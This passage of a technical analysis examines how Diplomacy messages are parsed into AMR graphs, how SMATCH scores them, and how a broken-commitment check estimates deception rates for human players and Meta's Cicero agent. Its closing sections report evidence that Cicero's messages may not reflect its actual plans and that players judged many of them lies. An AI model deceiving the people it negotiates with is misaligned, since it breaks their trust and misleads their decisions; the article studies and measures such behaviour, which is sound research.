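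So a program could compare at most about 7 per cent of the utterances, as they stand, with orders. The true figure is probably lower, because a graph can be complete without describing an order. For example, if Turkey offers Italy an alliance against Austria, a complete graph includes the allies and the enemy but no order to a unit.

Even with the empty graphs excluded, only 13 per cent of the 4,466 utterances with game information are complete. Experienced players were writing to others who had the same map open, so they had no reason to spell out where their fleets were. If a program could use the board to fill every gap in the 3,306 graphs with missing unit details, up to 44 per cent of the corpus would become comparable.

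It is also not entirely clear when a message should get an empty graph. Wongkamjan and colleagues describe an empty graph as a sign that the utterance has no move intent, and their example, "Lemme think about your idea", clearly fits. But their dictionary includes fear-01 and lie-08, which are not moves, and they say elsewhere that annotators decided how much to annotate based on how useful it would be for Diplomacy. A remark such as "Austria is scared of you" could therefore reasonably be annotated or left empty.

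A message with an empty graph can still be deceptive. In one conversation that Peskov and colleagues print, Italy assures Germany, "I have a reputation in this hobby for being sincere." Italy marked the message as a lie, and Germany believed it. The sentence contains no unit or province, so under the rules of the corpus it would most likely get an empty graph.

### Agreement between annotators, and a comparison with Catan

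Wongkamjan and colleagues report no measure of agreement between annotators, so it is unknown whether a second annotator would have made the same choices. They also give no link to the graphs, although anyone can download the messages that Peskov and colleagues collected. Single annotation is normal for AMR. The vast majority of graphs in the Linguistic Data Consortium's release had only one annotator, and its documentation warns that some inconsistencies and errors remain as a result. In the Diplomacy corpus, though, annotators also had to decide what to leave out, and nobody outside the project can check how consistently they did so.

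The closest comparison is a corpus of French conversations over the board game Catan, in which players trade resources such as stone and sheep. In *ding-01 :ARG0*, Kang, Boritchev and Coavoux (2025) annotated about 1,830 turns of speech by nine speakers. Two annotators independently annotated 160 examples, and their graphs scored 71.6 out of 100 on SMATCH, the standard measure of overlap between AMR graphs. The first AMR annotators had scored between 71 and 83, depending on the text and their experience.

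Many of the disagreements were over numbered roles, where one annotator used :ARG1 and the other used :ARG2. In a Diplomacy graph, that mistake would swap a unit and its destination. Other disagreements came from near-synonyms, such as own-01 and possess-01, and a short game dictionary should prevent some of these. Agreement on the Diplomacy corpus could be higher or lower than 71.6.

Kang and colleagues tried to annotate everything with meaning in conversation, whereas the Diplomacy annotators skipped whatever did not bear on the game. To do this, they extended AMR. They added a role for discourse markers, such as the "donc" ("so") with which French speakers begin a sentence, and found 459 of these markers. Another new role covers the "hum" people say only to show that they are listening. False starts get their own label if they make sense. The team left out coughs, laughter and hesitation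 sounds. Others can remove the additions to recover ordinary AMR. The team released the data under a free licence, beginning with version 0.1 of *ding-01* in May 2025.

Most of these additions would be of little use for checking promises, but it would help a good deal to let a variable in one utterance point to something in an earlier one, as Kang and colleagues do. For example, a player asks, "Tu veux de la pierre ?" ("You want stone?"), and soon afterwards adds, "Je te l'échange contre 3 moutons" ("I trade you 3 sheep for it"). In the graph of the second utterance, "it" is a link to the stone in the first. Such links can also connect utterances by different speakers.

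With links like that, an annotator could connect France's "Yes, we can do that" to Germany's proposal about Burgundy, and do the same for many of the 562 agreements without an object. Links could not fill in the unit details missing from 3,306 graphs if no player ever wrote those details down, such as where the Austrian army was.

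## Training a parser and scoring its graphs

Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a parser on the Diplomacy-AMR corpus so that it could produce graphs for messages no one had annotated. Its best version scored 66.6 out of 100 on SMATCH, which measures the overlap between graphs, compared with 22.8 for the parser they started from. Both scores are hard to interpret, partly because a graph with the wrong province can score higher than one that leads to the right order.

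### Writing a graph as text

The parser is a sequence-to-sequence model, the kind of program that developers also train to translate between languages. It reads one string of text and writes another, piece by piece. Suppose Germany writes, "My fleet in Skagerrak will move to Sweden." An annotator's graph could be:

```
(m / move-01
   :ARG1 (f / fleet
      :mod (g / country :name (n1 / name :op1 "Germany"))
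      :location (k / province :name (n2 / name :op1 "Skagerrak")))
   :ARG2 (w / province :name (n3 / name :op1 "Sweden")))
```

The line breaks are only for human readers. The model writes the graph on a single line and finishes each branch before starting the next, so everything about the fleet comes before the destination.

Wongkamjan and colleagues began with a model from amrlib, Brad Jascob's software library for AMR parsing. According to amrlib's *The parse_xfm model*, very little in the method is specific to AMR. The developer further trains a general text model, such as Facebook's BART or Google's T5, on pairs of sentences and graphs, as one would to translate English into German.

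These models often make small mistakes, such as leaving out a bracket. The software repairs what it can and returns nothing if it cannot rebuild a graph. It can also request several candidate graphs from the model, in case the first cannot be repaired.

A repaired graph can still be wrong. If the model left out the bracket that closes the description of the fleet, and the software added one at the end of the line, the graph would be well formed, but Sweden would be part of that description and the move would have no destination.

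The models work best on one sentence at a time, because AMR 3.0, the general English collection they learn from, consists mostly of single sentences. Diplomacy messages are often longer. England's offer to Germany has two sentences, and "there" in the second can't be understood without the first.

### How SMATCH compares two graphs

*Smatch* (Cai and Knight, 2013) treats a graph as a list of facts called triples. The graph for "The boy wants to go" has six triples. Three give the meanings of the variables (wanting, a boy and going), and three give the relations between them. The graph for "The boy wants the football" has five triples, four of which match triples in the first graph. If the first graph is the correct one and the parser produced the second, its precision is 4/5 and its recall is 4/6.

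SMATCH combines the two into an F-score:

F = 2PR / (P + R) = 2M / (A + B)

P is precision, R is recall, M is the number of matching triples, and A and B are the numbers of triples in the two graphs. For the two sentences about the boy, F is 8/11, or 73 on the usual scale of 0 to 100.

Variable names are arbitrary, so a program must first match the variables in one graph to those in the other. SMATCH uses the one-to-one pairing that gives the highest F-score. Two eight-variable graphs have 40,320 possible pairings, and larger graphs have far too many to check. The software therefore starts from several pairings and improves each by small changes. In Cai and Knight's tests, starting from one sensible guess and four random pairings found the best score every time.

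The graph of Germany's move has 18 triples: eight that identify what the variables stand for, seven that link the variables, and three that give the names "Germany", "Skagerrak" and "Sweden". If the parser writes "Denmark" instead of "Sweden" and gets everything else right, 17 triples match, so precision and recall are both 17/18 and the SMATCH score is 94.4. But the order becomes F SKA - DEN, which is a legal move, so checking it against the map would not expose the mistake. If Germany then moved to Sweden as promised, a program would wrongly classify the promise as broken.

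Other mistakes in the same graph would have these effects:

| Parser's mistake | Matching triples | SMATCH | Order, using the map to fill gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Denmark" instead of "Sweden" | 17 | 94.4 | F SKA - DEN (wrong) |
| "unit" instead of "fleet" | 17 | 94.4 | F SKA - SWE (right) |
| Skagerrak and Sweden swapped | 16 | 88.9 | F SWE - SKA (wrong) |
| Germany left out | 13 | 83.9 | F SKA - SWE (right) |

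Leaving out Germany lowers the score the most because the graph uses five triples to represent the owner. But the omission is harmless here, since only one unit can be in Skagerrak and the map shows who owns it.

To score a whole test set, Cai and Knight add up the triples from all the graphs before calculating precision and recall. Long graphs therefore count for more than short ones. An empty graph adds few triples or none, so a parser gets almost no credit for correctly finding that a message contains no game action, but it loses precision if it invents one.

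About half of the messages in the Diplomacy corpus have empty graphs, so it matters whether the parser can tell which messages contain a game action. Wongkamjan and colleagues relied on this ability in 60 games between copies of Cicero, where they let some copies send only messages in which the parser had found a game action. The SMATCH score doesn't measure how often the parser was right about this.

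### From 22.8 to 66.6

Wongkamjan and colleagues divided the corpus into 5,054 sentences for training, 1,415 for validation (checking progress during development) and 2,354 for testing. These total 8,823, which is 55 fewer than the 8,878 utterances they annotated. They do not explain the gap, which is less than one per cent of the corpus.

Wongkamjan and colleagues split the corpus by game, so the parser was not tested on conversations it had seen in training. Otherwise, if two players discussed a plan for several turns, training on the first half of the discussion could have helped the parser with the second half. However, the test may cover very few games. Wongkamjan and colleagues cite Peskov and colleagues for the split, and Peskov and colleagues trained on nine of their 12 games. If the division was the same, the test sentences come from at most two games and 14 players.

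For the Diplomacy training, the team dropped the AMR 3.0 sentences and raised the number of passes through the training data from 16 to 32. They then made three changes to what the parser receives with each message:

| Version of the parser | SMATCH | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on AMR 3.0 only | 22.8 | |
| Trained further on Diplomacy messages | 61.9 | 39.1 |
| Sender and recipient added | 64.6 | 2.7 |
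| Separate encodings for sender and recipient | 65.4 | 0.8 |
| Pronouns and some abbreviations replaced | 66.6 | 1.2 |

Adding the sender and recipient lets the parser replace "I" and "you" with country names, as the annotators did. The separate encodings are special tokens for the two players' identities, which presumably help the parser distinguish England as the sender from England as a country mentioned in the message.

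The last change replaces pronouns and abbreviations with full names before parsing, so the parser can copy the names instead of working them out. "I will support you there" becomes "England will support Germany there", and "SWE" becomes "Sweden". A simple substitution would go wrong with reported speech. If England wrote, "Russia told me 'I will take Sweden'", the substitution would replace "I" with "England", when "I" means Russia.

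Together these three changes added 4.7 points, far less than the training did. Wongkamjan and colleagues give one score for each version and no margin of error, so the gain of 0.8 in particular could be due to chance.

The parser's listed inputs do not include the map. Given "I will support you there", a parser without the map can only guess which fleets the annotators added, perhaps from where English and German fleets usually were in the training games. It would lose points on such messages even if it parsed the wording perfectly.

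Wongkamjan and colleagues report that the parser also has trouble with short replies, sometimes outputting an invalid move when a player writes only "Sure" or "Yes, I agree."

### What the low starting score shows

amrlib lists scores of 81.9 to 83.7 for its own sequence-to-sequence parsers on general English. Much of the drop to 22.8 on Diplomacy messages probably comes from a difference in annotation rules rather than from misinterpreted messages.

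The Diplomacy annotators left the graph for "Lemme think about your idea" empty. Under ordinary AMR rules, the graph would have seven triples, covering the thinking, the speaker, the idea and the person whose idea it was. A general parser that wrote this graph would be following its training, but all seven triples would count as errors. If two thirds of a parser's triples described things the annotators had chosen to skip, its precision could not exceed 33, and its SMATCH score could not exceed 50 even if it found every triple the annotators wrote.

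General parsers also lose points on messages about moves. They output "I" where the Diplomacy annotators wrote "England", and they aren't trained to add a fleet that the message doesn't mention.

Unfamiliar text alone does not necessarily lower a parser's score much. *Enhancing AMR Parsing with Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Barta, Hamerlik et al., 2025) tested SPRING, a widely used parser based on BART. SPRING scored 80.2 on AMR 3.0 and 81.1 on the children's book *The Little Prince*, which was not in its training data. Specialist text is harder, and parsers can score some 20 points lower on biomedical articles, but that is only about a third of the drop on Diplomacy.

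The score of 22.8 shows that the general parser was useless for this purpose without further training, but it is poor evidence that the parser misread what players wrote. The gain of 39.1 points is similarly ambiguous, because the parser was learning both how players write and what the annotators left out. Separate scores for the empty graphs and the 598 complete ones would help to distinguish the two, but Wongkamjan and colleagues report only the overall score.

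### Comparison with parsers for general English

The best parsers for general English score about 84 or 85. *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* (2025) reports that the LeakDistill parser scores 84.6 on AMR 3.0 and 86.1 on the older, slightly easier AMR 2.0. Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues ran six public parsers on the 1,898 test sentences of AMR 3.0 in *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026). SPRING scored highest at 84.5, and the others scored between 76.9 and 83.7.

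The Diplomacy parser scores 18 points lower, but the two scores are not directly comparable because the tasks differ. The Diplomacy task is harder partly because the parser learned from only 5,054 sentences, while AMR 3.0 has 55,635 for training, and partly because its target graphs can contain details that appear only on the map. It is also easier in some ways, since the game has seven powers, a fixed list of provinces and a small set of relevant actions. The large number of empty graphs also changes what the score measures.

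Small differences between scores from different sources may mean little, even on the same test set. For example, SPRING scores 84.5 in Kumar and colleagues' tests, 83.5 in amrlib's list and 80.2 in Barta and colleagues' paper.

When Cai and Knight compared pairs of human annotators on small batches of newspaper sentences, the scores ranged from 68 to 88. A parser that scores 84 is therefore about as close to the reference as one person is to another. Without an agreement score for the Diplomacy annotators, it isn't clear how much a parser could improve on 66.6.

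### Language models as parsers

Developers can also train a chat-style language model to write AMR graphs. Jascob tried this with several models and found them generally worse than BART, but later attempts came closer. In *Evaluation of Finetuned Large Language Models in Abstract Meaning Representation Parsing*, Ho (2025) trained four small models on AMR 3.0, using a method that runs on an ordinary gaming graphics card. Their scores ranged from 77.9 for Phi 3.5 to 80.4 for Llama 3.2. Ho says the test covered 1,722 sentences, the size of AMR 3.0's development set, so Kumar and colleagues may have tested on different sentences.

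Barta and colleagues started with an even smaller version of Llama 3.2, with one billion parameters. Ordinary training brought its SMATCH score to 79.6. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several graphs for a sentence and training favours those with the highest reward. The reward combined the SMATCH score with three checks on form, such as whether each frame had only the numbered participants allowed by its dictionary entry. This raised the SMATCH score to 81.9, higher than SPRING's in the same tests.

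Models not trained on AMR graphs do much worse. *GPT makes a poor AMR parser* reports a top score of 60, for GPT-4o with five examples in the prompt, and finds that asking for step-by-step reasoning did not help. Two open models that Kumar and colleagues tested without special training scored 12.1 and 9.0.

| Model | Preparation | SMATCH on general English | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeakDistill | Specialised AMR parser | 84.6 | *Survey of Abstract Meaning Representation* |
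| SPRING | Specialised AMR parser | 84.5 | Kumar and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | Training and reinforcement learning | 81.9 | Barta and colleagues |
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | Training | 80.4 | Ho |
| GPT-4o | Five examples in the prompt | 60 | *GPT makes a poor AMR parser* (2025) |
| Qwen3-32B | Instructions only | 12.1 | Kumar and colleagues |
| Ministral-14B | Instructions only | 9.0 | Kumar and colleagues |

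Training doesn't guarantee a high score in every language. In *An Empirical Study of Large Language Models for Vietnamese Abstract Meaning Representation*, Dinh, Ngo and colleagues (2025) trained several open models on Vietnamese. The best, a Qwen3 model, scored 58, which was among the top results in that year's competition.

Malformed graphs should be a minor problem in Diplomacy. In a second test, Ho sorted graphs by depth, the number of steps from the root to the furthest point. Llama 3.2 produced valid graphs for 99.2 per cent of sentences at depth 6, but only 76.4 per cent at depth 12. The graph of Germany's move is only three or four steps deep, depending on whether one counts the names. Developers could also prevent a model from writing anything that breaks the notation's grammar. That would eliminate missing brackets, but not errors such as confusing "Denmark" with "Sweden".

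A more useful safeguard would be to identify the graphs that are likely to be wrong. Kumar and colleagues had each parser produce several candidate graphs for a sentence and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. They measured how much the average quality of the remaining graphs improved when they discarded the most uncertain ones. On their scale, 0 is no better than discarding graphs at random and 1 is perfect. SPRING did best, with an average of only 0.265. The method was least reliable on sentences of nine tokens or fewer (a token is a word or part of one). This is a problem for Diplomacy, where the parser outputs moves that aren't in the message when given replies of a word or two.

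A language model may not need a graph to understand a message. In *On the (In)effectiveness of AMR Augmentation for Large Language Models*, Nguyen, Staiano and Sullivan (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models on 13 language tasks, with and without AMR graphs alongside the text. The graphs brought no consistent benefit. On the nine tasks with short inputs, only two of 36 comparisons showed a significant difference, one in favour of the graphs and one against. These experiments tested whether graphs help a model read, but in Diplomacy the graph also lets an ordinary program compare a message with the orders. A model that reads well would still have to produce its answer in a form the program can use.

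Nobody appears to have published a score for a current language model on the Diplomacy test set. Wongkamjan and colleagues thank Isabella Feng for exploring AMR parsing with language models, but they report no results. The low scores for prompted models on general English are a poor guide to how a current model would do, because they come from GPT-4o and the two open models, which are far weaker than the best models of late 2026.

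A fair test would give the model the Diplomacy annotation dictionary, some examples, the names of the sender and recipient, and the map. Without the dictionary and examples, it would probably annotate too much and lose points, as the original amrlib parser did. For now, only people with access to the annotated graphs can run this test.

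## From a parsed message to an order that can be checked

Even a perfect graph can lack parts of an order, as the graph for "just bumping Bulgaria from Romania" does. A program has to fill in the missing parts before comparing the graph with what the sender ordered. Wongkamjan and colleagues document only part of this process, so anyone rebuilding their system would have to decide the rest.

| Step | In England's offer to Germany | What Wongkamjan and colleagues document |
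|---|---|---|
| Resolve "you" and "there" | Germany and Sweden | Country names replace pronouns before parsing. They describe nothing for "there". |
| Fill in the missing units | The fleets in Norway and Skagerrak | Annotators used the map. They describe no such step for the program. |
| Attach a bare "Sure" to a proposal | Germany accepts the move to Sweden | Agreeing counts as committing. The program looks back one message. |
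| Fix the turn | This turn or the next | Nothing |
| Discard impossible orders | None | Nothing, and at least one invalid move reached the comparison. |

### Completing the order

A parser can learn from the annotated graphs that "there" usually means a province named earlier in the message. It has less evidence when the province is named in a different message. *Should I Trust You?*, by Wongkamjan and colleagues, includes a conversation in which Italy asks Austria for support into Greece, then refers to Greece only as "there" in a separate message: "From there, I can support you into Bulgaria."

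Renegade Game Studios' rulebook requires players to follow a badly written order if it has only one possible meaning. A program could reasonably apply the same rule when a message doesn't name the unit. It would list every order the sender could legally give, keep those that fit the graph, and use the result if only one remains. The program in *Should I Trust You?* produces complete orders such as A BER - KIE, so it must fill in missing details, but the paper does not explain how.

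A short reply has to be read together with the proposal it answers. Wongkamjan and colleagues treat agreeing to a proposal as the same as committing to the action directly, although it is debatable whether every "Sure" is a promise. The program also has to check whose action is being proposed. In one of their games, Germany wrote, "I am going to try to move to English Channel", and England answered, "Sure". England had committed to nothing, except perhaps not to object, so it would be a mistake for the program to record the move as England's commitment.

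Looking back only one message also misses agreements that players reach gradually. Wongkamjan and colleagues give the example of France and Germany, who discussed their plans at length and agreed to demilitarise their border. Germany then moved into the Ruhr, and the program did not detect the breach. Players often send several messages in a row, so the latest one may not contain the proposal. Messages may also arrive out of order. In the conversation about Greece, Italy apologises to Austria because connection problems had scrambled them.

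In the same conversation, Italy offers support from Greece, where it has no unit yet, so the offer is for a later turn. A program that rejected every order that was impossible on the current board would discard this real offer, so it needs to work out which turn an order is for before testing whether the order is legal.

A legality test also has to separate impossible orders from orders that merely fail. DPjudge, a program that resolves Diplomacy orders, can mark a fleet's convoy order void either because the army doesn't exist or because the army exists but did not order the matching move. For checking promises, only the nonexistent army is a reason to discard the order. A player who ordered the promised convoy kept the promise, even if the army did not move. The test must also allow an army to move by convoy between provinces that are not adjacent, such as London and Edinburgh.

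Wongkamjan and colleagues report one case that a legality test would have caught. Turkey wrote to Italy, "If you retreat from Serbia into Budapest, then I'm in", and Italy replied, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged". The parser turned Italy's reply into a move to Serbia. Wongkamjan and colleagues call this move invalid, yet their check flagged Italy for not making it. A correct parse might not have helped. Players write retreats after the turn's orders have been resolved, so the retreat to Budapest would also have been missing from Italy's movement orders, whether or not Italy meant what it said.

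### The broken-commitment check

Once the program has an order, the comparison is simple. Let *a* be the action the sender committed to, and let O(sender) be the set of the sender's final orders. The broken-commitment check is:

BC = 1 if *a* ∉ O(sender), and BC = 0 if *a* ∈ O(sender)

The symbol ∉ means "is not in". If Germany agrees to move its fleet from Skagerrak to Sweden, *a* is F SKA - SWE, and the check returns 1 unless that exact order is among Germany's final orders.

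The result is 1 whatever the reason for the change. Germany might attack England in Norway, or it might move to Denmark to defend itself against France and forget to tell England. Wongkamjan and colleagues accept that the move to Denmark may involve no intention to deceive, but they still count it as deception because it leaves England with a false belief. England might, for example, waste an order supporting a move that never happens.

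The formula does not fit promises to refrain from something. In one example, France agreed to keep Burgundy clear, marked its message to Germany as true, and then moved there. Wongkamjan and colleagues report that the check caught the broken promise. But no order means "stay out of Burgundy", so the formula, read literally, would return 1 even if France had stayed out. For such promises, the check has to be reversed so that it returns 1 if France orders any unit into Burgundy. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not say whether they reversed it, and the example alone doesn't show that the program parsed the promise correctly.

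### Initial intents and the persuasion test

To test whether a message changed someone's mind, the program looks at the recipient's orders instead of the sender's. Here *a* is the action that the sender suggested, and I(recipient) is the recipient's initial intent:

Per = 1 if *a* ∈ O(recipient) and *a* ∉ I(recipient), and Per = 0 otherwise

So the recipient must have ordered the suggested action and must not have planned it beforehand.

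Wongkamjan and colleagues collected the intents during 24 games between people and copies of Cicero. The game's interface asked human players to enter their planned orders before each turn's negotiation. Asking players is a direct way to learn their intents, but it depends on how seriously they took the request, and they had only ten minutes for each movement turn. If a player entered a hasty plan and expected to change it, almost any suggestion they later followed would count as persuasion.

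The team used Cicero's logs instead of asking it for a plan, because Cicero writes its messages from a set of planned orders. But the logs hold more than one plan per turn. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022), by Meta's research team, explains that Cicero plans again before each message, taking the conversation so far into account. Each plan also contains the orders Cicero would like the recipient to give. Only Cicero's own orders, from a plan made before the turn's first message, are comparable to what the human players entered.

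Wongkamjan and colleagues define initial intents as those that come before any communication, but they do not explain how they selected Cicero's initial intents from the logs. They count 2,632 intents for the 99 places Cicero filled, or about 27 each, although the games typically lasted 14 movement turns. The human players have about 19 each, which is also more than 14, so at least some of the surplus may come from retreats and builds.

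If any of Cicero's plans came from later in the negotiation, they could already include a suggestion that Cicero had accepted, in which case the test would miss the persuasion. This could affect one of the paper's main comparisons, in which people persuaded other people in 21.1 per cent of attempts but persuaded Cicero in only 8.6 per cent.

Even with reliable intents, the test detects a change of plan but not its cause. Germany might switch to Sweden because of something Russia wrote, and England would still get the credit. If England and Russia both suggested the move, both would get credit. England would get no credit for talking Germany out of abandoning a good plan, because the final order would match the initial one.

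### Three outcomes of England's offer

Suppose Germany answers England's offer with "Sure", and the program correctly reads this as a commitment to F SKA - SWE. These are the results for three possible outcomes:

| Germany's initial intent | Germany's final order | Broken commitment by Germany | Persuasion by England |
|---|---|---|---|
| F SKA - SWE | F SKA - SWE | 0 | 0 |
| F SKA - NTH | F SKA - SWE | 0 | 1 |
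| F SKA - NTH | F SKA - NWY | 1 | 0 |

In the top row, Germany had always planned to move to Sweden, so England did not persuade it. In the middle row, Germany gave up a move to the North Sea and did what England suggested. In the bottom row, Germany attacked England's fleet in Norway.

If Germany had planned the attack on Norway before the negotiation began, the case would be more suspicious, because Germany would have agreed to one move after writing down another. The broken-commitment check would still give the bottom row the same verdict, because it does not use the initial intent.

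If Germany never replies, it has made no commitment and the check has nothing to test, though England may still have persuaded it. England's own promise needs a separate check, which looks for F NWY S F SKA - SWE among England's orders. If England gave that order, it kept its word, even if Germany attacked Norway.

### How parsing errors become broken promises

Each unit receives exactly one order per turn. If Germany promises F SKA - SWE and orders it, but the parser assigns that fleet a different order, the parsed order cannot appear in Germany's final orders, so the check always returns 1. If the parser also names the wrong unit, the parsed order can match a final order only by chance. If the parser finds no action, the check has nothing to compare, and the message is treated as honest.

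A small rate of misreading can therefore swamp the real broken promises. Suppose players make 1,000 promises and break 20. The parser reads 90 per cent correctly, misreads 5 per cent and misses 5 per cent, with the same rates for kept and broken promises. If every misreading leads to a flag, the results are:

| | Kept promises | Broken promises |
|---|---|---|
| Read correctly | 882, not flagged | 18, flagged |
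| Misread | 49, flagged | 1, flagged |
| Missed | 49, not flagged | 1, not flagged |

The program flags 68 promises as broken, but only 19 of them were, so players who broke 2 per cent of their promises appear to have broken 6.8 per cent. A parser that misread nothing but missed half of the promises would flag 10, all correctly, and players would appear to have broken 1 per cent.

Lies also go undetected in practice when the parser misses an action. The lie detector in *Should I Trust You?* is a trained classifier that relies on parsed proposals, though it does not use this check. Wongkamjan and colleagues found that 41 of the 61 lies the detector missed had no logical form. Many of these 41 may have contained no move to parse, since all of them fell outside the paper's category for deceptive moves.

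Testing for legality would remove false alarms like the one about Serbia, but it would also let a broken promise pass as honest if the parser had turned that promise into an impossible order.

In the persuasion test, a misread suggestion is unlikely to be among the recipient's final orders, so the test usually returns 0. Parsing errors therefore tend to make players look less persuasive as well as less honest.

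These biases may not affect all players equally. Wongkamjan and colleagues trained the parser on messages between people, and they describe Cicero's communication as more transactional than human players'. If the parser misreads one kind of player more often, that kind will appear to break more promises even if both kinds are equally honest.

### Orders that almost match

Exact matching can also give the wrong answer when the parser has made no mistake. Suppose England has a second fleet in Denmark and uses it, instead of the one in Norway, to support Germany into Sweden. Germany gets the promised help, but the check returns 1 because F NWY S F SKA - SWE is missing from England's orders. England's message never mentioned Norway. The program added Norway when completing the order.

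One way to avoid this is to leave the missing detail unspecified and accept any English order that supports F SKA - SWE. The same approach would work for "I'm moving to Brest", which any Austrian move to Brest would satisfy. It would not help when a player describes an order loosely. England once told Germany, "Yeah I am holding London", then moved its army away, and the check correctly flagged this. But if the army had stayed in London to support another unit, an exact comparison would still have flagged England, because the order would have been a support and not a hold.

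A player can also give the promised order but make it useless. In one of Renegade Game Studios' examples, France orders A PAR S A RUH - BUR, which supports a German army into Burgundy. France also orders its own army in Burgundy to hold. The rules do not let a player help dislodge their own unit, so the support has no effect and the German attack fails. If France had promised only the support, the check would return 0. France might have done this deliberately or because it misunderstood the rule.

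Even if the promised order succeeds, Germany can still harm England with its other orders. Germany could move to Sweden as agreed and, on the same turn, attack Norway from the North Sea with support from another fleet in the Norwegian Sea. England's unsupported fleet in Norway would have to retreat. The check would return 0 because Germany's orders include F SKA - SWE. Germany promised nothing about its other fleets, but England would probably not have offered its support if it had known about the attack.

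## How accurate the resulting verdicts are

Wongkamjan and colleagues had experts judge 4,792 messages from their games between people and Cicero, and compared the experts' verdicts with those of the broken-commitment check. The experts considered about half of the messages the check flagged to be lies, and the check flagged about 70 per cent of the messages they considered lies. The researchers then used the check to show that people break more commitments than Cicero. This finding still holds after correcting for the check's errors, provided the check errs about equally often on people and on Cicero.

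### The broken-commitment check against expert judgement

The whole validation comes down to four counts:

| | Check flagged the message | Check did not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts saw a lie | 20 | 8 |
| Experts saw no lie | 19 | 4,745 |

Precision is 20 out of 39, or 0.51, and recall is 20 out of 28, or 0.71. Both figures are rough because there are so few lies. The 95 per cent intervals, calculated with Wilson's method because it suits small counts, are 0.36 to 0.66 for precision and 0.53 to 0.85 for recall. The check flags 19 of 4,764 honest messages, a false-positive rate of about 0.4 per cent, with an interval of 0.26 to 0.62 per cent.

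The check made 27 mistakes, only one fewer than a program that never flags anything would make. However, a message it flags has a 51 per cent chance of being a lie, compared with 0.6 per cent for messages overall.

Wongkamjan and colleagues had expected higher precision, and they partly blame parsing errors, such as reading Italy's conditional promise to retreat as a move to Serbia. The sample has 170 honest messages for every lie, so even rare errors of this kind can lower precision noticeably.

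Some of the 19 false alarms may not be parsing errors. The experts judged whether a message was a lie, but the check also flags promises that players made in good faith and later dropped. This difference also affects recall. If a player agrees to an alliance and secretly works against the ally, an expert can call the agreement a lie, but there is no order for the check to look for.

The experts missed most of the messages that senders had marked as lies. In a sample of 1,611 messages sent by people, the senders had marked 75 as lies and the experts identified 16, with only 3 in common. The recall of 0.71 therefore applies only to lies that an expert can recognise, and recall for everything players meant as a lie would probably be much lower. Recipients were worse judges than the check, although they had to decide before seeing the orders. They suspected 289 of the 1,868 messages that people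 received, and the experts agreed on 5 of those.

The persuasion test did better, with a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72, but Wongkamjan and colleagues don't give the counts, so confidence intervals can't be calculated. Higher precision is to be expected, since a misread suggestion rarely triggers a flag.

### Did people break more commitments than Cicero?

In the 24 games, the check flagged between 0.6 and 1.5 per cent of messages, depending on who wrote to whom. The false-positive rate is 0.4 per cent, so false alarms could account for much of each figure.

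A standard way to correct for this, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, appears in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). Let *p* be the share of messages flagged, *t* the true share of broken commitments, R the recall and *f* the false-positive rate. The flags consist of the broken commitments that the check catches and the honest messages that it flags by mistake:

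p = R × t + f × (1 − t)

Solving for the true share gives:

t = (p − f) / (R − f)

Take the 5,151 messages that people sent to Cicero, of which the check flagged 63. At a false-positive rate of 0.4 per cent, about 20 of those flags would be false alarms, leaving 43 real ones. The check catches only 71 per cent of real cases, so 43 caught means about 60 in total, or 1.16 per cent of the messages. The same calculation for all four groups gives:

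| Sender and recipient | Messages | Flagged | Share flagged | Expected false alarms | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 2,276 | 35 | 1.54% | 9 | 1.60% |
| Person to Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.22% | 20 | 1.16% |
| Cicero to person | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% | 28 | 0.51% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% | 53 | 0.25% |

False alarms and missed cases roughly cancel out for people, but more than half of the flags for Cicero are probably false alarms. With the recipients combined, correcting for these errors barely changes people's rate, from 1.32 to 1.30 per cent, but lowers Cicero's from 0.64 to 0.34 per cent. People's rate is about twice Cicero's before the correction and nearly four times Cicero's after it.

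The size of the difference depends heavily on the false-positive rate. At the bottom of that rate's interval, 0.26 per cent, the corrected rates would be about 1.5 per cent for people and 0.5 per cent for Cicero. At the top, they would be about 1.0 per cent for people and almost zero for Cicero, and the rate between copies of Cicero would be negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the same correction to a different classifier, sets negative estimates to zero.

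People stay ahead of Cicero in every case, but the formula guarantees this because it subtracts the same number from both groups and divides both by the same number, which cannot reverse their order. The formula assumes that the check is equally accurate on both groups, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) calls judge invariance. The validation table can't show whether this is true because it combines messages from people and Cicero.

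The difference between people and Cicero would disappear if the false-positive rate were about 0.9 per cent on people's messages and 0.2 per cent on Cicero's. Those rates would still average roughly 0.4 per cent, and both groups would then break commitments in about 0.6 per cent of messages. A fourfold difference in error rates seems unlikely, because the parser was trained on people's messages and should parse them at least as accurately as Cicero's. But people may write more of the short or tangled replies that it parses incorrectly.

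Validating the two groups separately would resolve this but would require many more labelled messages. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applied separate corrections to two groups in another setting, and the interval for the difference in their scores ran from −0.146 to +0.197, too wide to show which group scored higher.

The experts' own labels provide some evidence that doesn't depend on the parser. The 1,611 messages from people came from four games. Four average games would contain about 4,600 messages, so the 1,611 are probably among the 4,792 messages in the validation. If so, the experts found 16 lies among 1,611 messages from people (1.0 per cent) and 12 among 3,181 from Cicero (0.4 per cent). A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in 50 times if the messages were independent. They are not fully independent, since a few players in a few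 games could account for most of the lies, but the result is in the same direction as the check's.

The rates are also per message rather than per commitment, so a player who rarely commits to anything will have a low rate of broken commitments. Cicero's more transactional style suggests that it made more commitments per message, and so kept a larger share of them than the table implies. Wongkamjan and colleagues do not report how many commitments either side made.

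Keeping commitments is also a narrow kind of honesty. Jonathan May, one of the paper's authors, told the Information Sciences Institute that what Cicero says is "not reflective of what it's actually doing". That is hard to reconcile with a broken-commitment rate below 1 per cent, unless most of the mismatch comes from messages with no order to check. People playing against Cicero marked 14.4 per cent of its messages as lies, compared with 7.1 per cent of messages from other people.

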